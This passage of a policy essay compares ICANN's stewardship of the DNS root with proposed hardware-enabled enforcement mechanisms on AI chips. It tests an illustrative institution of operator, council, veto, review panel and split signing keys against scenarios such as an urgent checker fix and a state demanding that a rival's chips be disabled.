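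Other sources are more favourable. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) presents ICANN as a successful case of polycentric governance, where independent centres share authority. Tech Policy Press' *Why Internet Governance Must Inform AI Governance*, written before the UK's AI summit of November 2023, gives the need for inclusion as its first lesson. Renata Mielli of Brazil's internet steering committee took a middle position at a 2025 workshop. According to Digital Watch's *WS #187 Bridging Internet AI Governance From Theory to Practice*, she thought that freedom and interoperability could carry over to AI but that net neutrality might not, because AI systems are not neutral.

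### A small root with a large job

McElroy wrote that "AI has no root", and asked whether this made AI harder or easier to govern. In a comment on his essay, Mark Datysgeld argued that the DNS had a chokepoint because everyone needs the same root, and that this was unlikely to recur. People who dislike the rules on an AI model can copy its weights (the numbers it learned in training), retrain it and run it elsewhere. He thought the useful question was where AI's chokepoints are, and suggested the supply of computing power as a possible one.

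Enforcement hardware would create a root at that chokepoint, but only for the chips that contain it. Datysgeld pointed out that open models running on an ordinary consumer graphics card can already do many legal and illegal things. Aarne and Petrie accept this limit and would probably exempt consumer chips, governing only the most powerful systems.

The keys would be as small as the DNS root key, but the organisation managing them would have much more work than PTI and would look more like a weapons inspectorate than a registry. PTI maintains a short file and can check most requests from a desk. The international body that Aarne and Petrie describe would have to agree on a trusted design, decide which chips count as relevant to AI, and keep a register of chips, data centres and chip factories. Inspectors would visit registered sites at random. Somebody would also have to take a census of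 the powerful chips made before the scheme began.

The chokepoint may also be temporary. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, counts fewer than two dozen factories that could make advanced chips in 2023, and explains that governments can impose hardware rules only while production stays this concentrated. China is spending heavily to reduce that concentration. Ansari expects the most useful mechanisms to take about as long to develop and spread as the concentration may last. The DNS root had no such deadline, since its users had strong reasons to keep using it.

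### How far an operator can avoid making policy

PTI can usually tell whether a request is valid by checking that the right people consented and that the new name server works. Some AI rules would be nearly as simple. If a council limits a training run to 10^26 operations, an operator can enter that number and the chips can count the operations. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have an expert panel revise such limits regularly, so the operator would not make the policy decision.

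Most of what people fear from AI is harder to count. Aarne and Petrie point out that a rule enforced entirely on the chip would need a program that could tell whether any given computation was dangerous. They doubt this is fully possible, partly because the rules would concern new technology that its own developers do not yet understand. As a compromise, they suggest that chips block a few clear cases while developers share verified test results for the rest. Someone must then judge those results, and that person makes policy with each judgment, even if policymaking is formally someone else's job.

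The second premise therefore holds for numerical limits but weakens as the rules target the actual danger more directly. The DNS also had hard cases, such as disputed transfers of country-code domains, but they were a small part of the work.

### Who would belong to the community

The IANA transition's designers started with three communities that already used the functions and wrote the policies for them. Izumi Okutani of JPNIC, Japan's address registry, thought it had also helped that participants arrived without fixed positions. She was speaking two months after the transfer, on a workshop panel about whether others could copy the process. Digital Watch's *A post IANA transition ICANN* (2016) reports her concern that the approach might work only where participants share a goal. Farzaneh Badii of the University of Hamburg doubted that it would suit every institution. Other speakers were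 more hopeful and suggested trying it in free trade agreements or at the ITU.

Nobody in the report of that session mentions AI, but Okutani's concern applies well to enforcement hardware. The customers for chip keys would be AI developers and data centres, the organisations the rules restrain. Most of the people the rules protect will never buy such a chip. ICANN has a similar gap between registries and ordinary users, but both groups want domain names to work.

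PTI's customers complain about errors and delays because those hurt them. A committee of chip owners would likewise report a wrongly blocked training run within hours, but it would have little reason to report that the operator had missed a violation. Someone else would have to look for missed violations.

Existing AI institutions also differ from those of the internet. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (2026) compares the IETF with the Agentic AI Foundation, which develops protocols for AI agents. Anyone can take part in the IETF, though critics allege that companies capture it through employees who attend "as individuals". In the foundation, a few industry representatives make the main decisions. By contrast, *The Last Vote* (2025) proposes vetoes and appeals for stakeholder groups in governing high-risk language models. This is the closest of these proposals to the Empowered Community, but it concerns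 models, not hardware.

Funding would matter too, as Mok's point about domain fees suggests. A levy on chip sales could pay for travel and staff so that poorer groups could take part, but it would also give the institution a financial interest in higher chip sales.

### Discipline without a strong sanction

*From Firms to Computation* credits ICANN with "graduated sanctions", from community pressure to the removal of the Board. In practice, the intermediate sanctions are weak. ALAC could not find a second supporter for either of its petitions, and the .web panel could declare a breach without deciding what happened next.

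Bekele also cites the .persiangulf arbitration, which she says lasted eleven years and cost over $274,000 in panel fees. By her account, the panel dismissed it in January 2026 because the claimant company had been dissolved in Bahrain in 2018, and nobody had noticed. One neglected case is weak evidence about the whole system, but it suggests that ICANN's review process can go on for years without much supervision.

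The community's power to withhold consent is more promising. ICANN's Board cannot change a Fundamental Bylaw without the community's consent, and a similar requirement would suit the list of people who may approve chip firmware. In Petrie and Aarne's scheme, an update can rewrite that list, so the list needs more protection than any single rule.

### What states would be giving up

In the 2016 IANA transition, the United States gave up a power it had never openly used, and other governments lost nothing. An agreement on enforcement hardware, by contrast, would require the strongest states to accept limits on their own chips and to trust an outside institution with a technology they may consider as important as nuclear weapons.

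Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that international cooperation on AI includes companies and civil society but develops "in the shadow of the state hierarchy". Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disabling is political, because many states will refuse to give anyone that much leverage over them. Petrie and colleagues also think states could see a binding set of rules as a violation of their sovereignty.

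ICANN's refusal to remove Russia's domains in 2022 is some evidence that a private institution can stay neutral under pressure. It is weaker evidence about whether states would trust such an institution with their chips. Russia could have restored .ru for its own citizens by ordering its internet providers to change their settings, but no comparable order would restart a locked chip.

### Coordination and restraint

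The DNS root solves a coordination problem. Suppose two network operators each gain 10 from using the same root, and one that leaves on its own gains only 2. Both will stay without any policing.

A safety rule creates a different problem. Suppose that two AI developers each gain 6 if both obey the rule and 3 if both ignore it. If only one breaks it, the cheat gains 9 and the other gets 2. Each developer then does better by cheating whatever the other does (9 instead of 6, or 3 instead of 2), although both would prefer mutual obedience to mutual cheating. If a cheat is caught with probability *q* and pays a penalty *F*, obeying is worthwhile as long as

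9 − *qF* < 6, or *qF* > 3

If the chance of detection is 50%, the penalty must be more than 6, which is everything the developer gains from the agreement. The numbers are invented, and a developer that fears an accident may obey without any penalty. But ICANN has never needed such a penalty to keep people using its root, so its record does not show that a similar body could impose one.

Several other differences follow from this one.

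| | DNS root | Enforcement hardware |
|---|---|---|
| What users want | One shared root | Often, fewer limits on their own work |
| How they can leave | Change the resolver's settings | Break the chip's protection or obtain other chips |
| Who can replace the trust anchor | The resolver's operator | Only the approved signers, and sometimes nobody |
| Main cost of delay so far, or expected | Money and lost competition | Unsafe training, or safe work that stays blocked |
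| Need for state force | Low | High |

A trust anchor may be harder to replace in a chip than in the DNS. When ICANN changed the root key in October 2026, an administrator with an outdated resolver could install the new key by hand. Ansari describes one chip design that stores its public keys in permanent read-only memory. If someone stole the matching private key or the signing algorithm became unsafe, the owner might have to replace the chip. ICANN plans to change the root's own algorithm by 2029, so algorithm changes are a normal part of managing keys.

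The option to leave also protects DNS users from ICANN. If ICANN abused the root badly enough, network operators could, as a last resort, agree to switch to a different one. Enforcement hardware would be designed to prevent this, so the institutions controlling it would have to be better than ICANN's to give users the same protection.

Delays in ICANN's disputes have mostly cost money. The Board took sixteen months to decide the .web complaints after the ruling became final, and Verisign and its rivals bore most of the expense. Ansari reports that the computing power used to train leading AI systems has doubled about every six months, which would mean more than sixfold growth in sixteen months. In that time, a limit on training compute could become far too strict for safe models, or too loose because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing.

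ICANN's procedures would be too slow even for the firmware. The Empowered Community can take 49 days to reject a decision if each body uses its full time, not counting the public forum. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the earliest firmware versions might expire after a month, so a version could expire before a challenge to it was resolved.

The last difference is that AI enforcement hardware would need the backing of governments. NTIA said in advance that it would not hand its role to a government-led body, and the DNS could manage without one because nobody had to be forced to use the root. But a signature cannot stop a factory from making chips without the enforcement mechanism, and only a state can ban the sale of those chips, search a data centre or punish a smuggler.

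### An illustrative design

The following hypothetical design combines parts of ICANN's structure with changes based on ICANN's disputes. Its numbers are there only to make the tests concrete.

| Part | Membership | Powers and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | A separate nonprofit company | Prepares firmware, keeps records and arranges signing, but cannot write rules |
| Rule council | Fifteen members, three from each of five groups | Passes general rules with ten votes, but cannot name an owner or a country |
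| Customer committee | Data centres and AI developers, with independent safety inspectors | Monitors the operator and can start a process to replace it |
| Community veto | Governments, chip makers, chip owners, safety researchers and civil society | Three groups can reject a rule within 14 days if no more than one objects |
| Review panel | Three members of a permanent pool of judges | Can suspend or cancel a decision and set a deadline for a new one, but cannot write rules |
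| Key holders | Seven institutions, with no more than two from any bloc of countries | Five must sign, after checking that the others followed the procedure |

Customers would contract directly with the operator, as the regional internet registries do with ICANN. Inspectors from rival blocs would certify the chips in the factory.

Every chip would also need a licence, renewed weekly, that sets the oldest firmware the chip may run. All chips would share the same licence, so nobody could withhold it from a single owner. A chip without a current licence could still run small jobs.

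The threshold of five signatures follows from the limit of two key holders in each bloc, because five signatures must come from at least three blocs. Blocking the use of the keys takes three refusals, so no bloc can do that alone either.

### An urgent fix to a faulty checker

Suppose a researcher finds that the proof checker accepts some false proofs, which would let a developer run a forbidden program. Under the normal procedure, the council would vote and the five groups would then have 14 days to object. Publishing the repair for discussion would show attackers where the flaw is.

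The design therefore needs an emergency procedure for repairing flaws. Two independent laboratories would test the repair in private, and five key holders would sign it. The next weekly licence would exclude the old version, so a dishonest owner could exploit the flaw for up to a week after the signing. Without the weekly licence, that owner could keep using the faulty version until that version expired, perhaps three months later. The council would have 30 days to approve the emergency version or replace it.

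These key holders would have to sign 52 times a year, while PTI holds about four ceremonies a year. If each holder is available on a given day with probability 0.8, the first attempt will fail in about 15 per cent of weeks, or nearly eight a year. If they can try on three separate days each week, and their absences are independent, all three attempts will fail in about one week every six years. Holders who can sign from their own offices should miss fewer signings, but their keys would be easier to reach.

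An operator might also be tempted to use an emergency procedure to add a rule without a vote. PTI changed its own procedures during the pandemic for good reasons, and a future operator could claim equally good reasons. Chips could require different levels of approval for different changes, so that the signatures needed for an emergency repair to the checker would not be enough to approve a new rule or a new list of key holders.

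### A demand to disable a rival's chips

Suppose a powerful state demands during a crisis that the operator disable its rival's chips. The operator could not comply by withholding a licence, because the licence is the same for everyone. The state would need a general rule that happened to hurt its rival, such as a limit on a type of chip that the rival's companies prefer. To pass that rule, it would need ten votes in a council where governments hold three, then five signatures when its own bloc has two. The review panel could also suspend the rule. This is stronger protection than Russia's domains had in 2022, when they depended on ICANN's refusal.

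Splitting the keys would not stop a state from going around the institution. A court in the operator's home country could order the operator to stop preparing licences, which would restrict everyone's chips. The DNS root has a similar weakness, because Verisign may suspend its service to comply with American law. A government could also order a chip maker on its territory to add a secret off-switch to later chips.

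The problem is harder if the rival really is cheating, for example by secretly running chips that it has reported lost. Aarne and Petrie think that refusing licences to the missing chips would restore some confidence, but this design has no way to refuse them. Adding one would require somebody to decide which chips are missing, and a hostile state would try to influence that decision. ICANN could treat neutrality as a complete answer to Ukraine, but an institution that exists to restrain dangerous behaviour cannot always rely on neutrality alone.

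### A rule that chip makers oppose

For the third test, suppose the council wants every device to contain two guarantee processors, one from each of two rival blocs. Aarne and Petrie give the example of the cost of security rising from 5 to 10 per cent. Chip makers object to the expense, as do the data centres that would pay it.

Those two groups have six of the fifteen votes, enough to defeat a rule that needs ten. If the council required only nine votes, the rule would pass only if all nine other members supported it, so one government with a large chip industry could stop it. If the rule passed, the two industry groups could reverse it through the community veto only if a third group joined them.

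Even then, chip makers could refuse to build the device. ICANN has leverage over domain registries because a registry is useless without an entry in the root, but a chip works without the council's approval. The rule would therefore depend on governments banning the sale of chips that don't comply. Aarne and Petrie add that a state with its own chip production could gradually leave the agreement by making unrestricted chips again.

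The design is therefore strongest against a single government that wants to abuse the system and weakest against an industry that wants to avoid oversight, which is probably the more common problem.

### Other institutions on the same tests

| Institution | Urgent fix | Demand to disable a rival's chips | Rule that chip makers oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative design | Days, with an emergency route | Hard to carry out, even when justified | Industry can probably block it |
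| Treaty body | Fast only if states delegate the power in advance | Depends on the voting rules | Possible once states pass laws |
| National regulator | Fast | The regulator may obey its own government | Possible at home, despite lobbying |
| Manufacturer alone | Fastest | Its home government may compel it | Unlikely to exist |
| Keys split among states | As slow as the slowest required signer | The rival can refuse to sign | Possible if no state protects its own industry |

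**The manufacturer** has the simplest task, because it already knows the chip and can sign its own repair. CNAS (2024), a Washington research centre, notes that Apple uses hardware to keep unauthorised applications off iPhones and that Google checks its data centre chips remotely. These systems work, but they enforce the companies' own rules. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) points out that when hardware proves what it is running, anyone relying on that proof must trust the manufacturer and the way it manages its keys. A rival state would have little reason to accept that.

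**A national regulator** can act quickly and has legal authority. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that governments might license chips if the risks justify it or when they deal with "less trusted actors". That is a reasonable use of export policy, but it is also the situation in the second test, with the regulator carrying out the demand. A regulator is much better suited to governing companies at home than other countries.

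A treaty body would have more legitimacy abroad. Al Ramiah and colleagues take the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons as models. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of such comparisons, finds that most analyses stress the differences between nuclear technology and AI, including how much faster AI changes than institutions do. Many of the works it covers oppose copying any single organisation. Ansari adds that the IAEA works with its members' consent and cannot shut down a reactor remotely. A treaty body that held chip licences would have a remote shutdown power that the IAEA lacks, and states would probably bargain hard over it.

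**Keys split among states** do best on the second test, because a rival whose signature is required can refuse to sign. A refusal could also delay an urgent repair. Ansari classes shared cryptographic control of training runs as speculative, with no prototype, and the open questions he lists include who chooses the signers and what happens when one does not respond. If the others could proceed after a deadline, such as 48 hours of silence, an attacker could remove a state's veto by cutting off its communications for that long.

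ICANN's experience is more useful for answering these open questions than as a blueprint for the whole institution. States could keep the keys while a separate operator prepared the firmware and outsiders watched the signings. A review panel could suspend a decision and demand reasons by a fixed date. Changing the list of signers could require wider consent than passing an ordinary rule. Companies, researchers and civil society could have the right to inspect records. They could also force a public hearing without a second supporter, which ALAC could not do. They would not have a veto, so the industry groups in the third test could delay a rule but not defeat it by themselves.

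This arrangement would be easier for powerful states to accept, and it would have the legal force that the illustrative design lacks. But most countries would not have their own key, while Aarne and Petrie suggest that a large company might have enough leverage to negotiate a vote.
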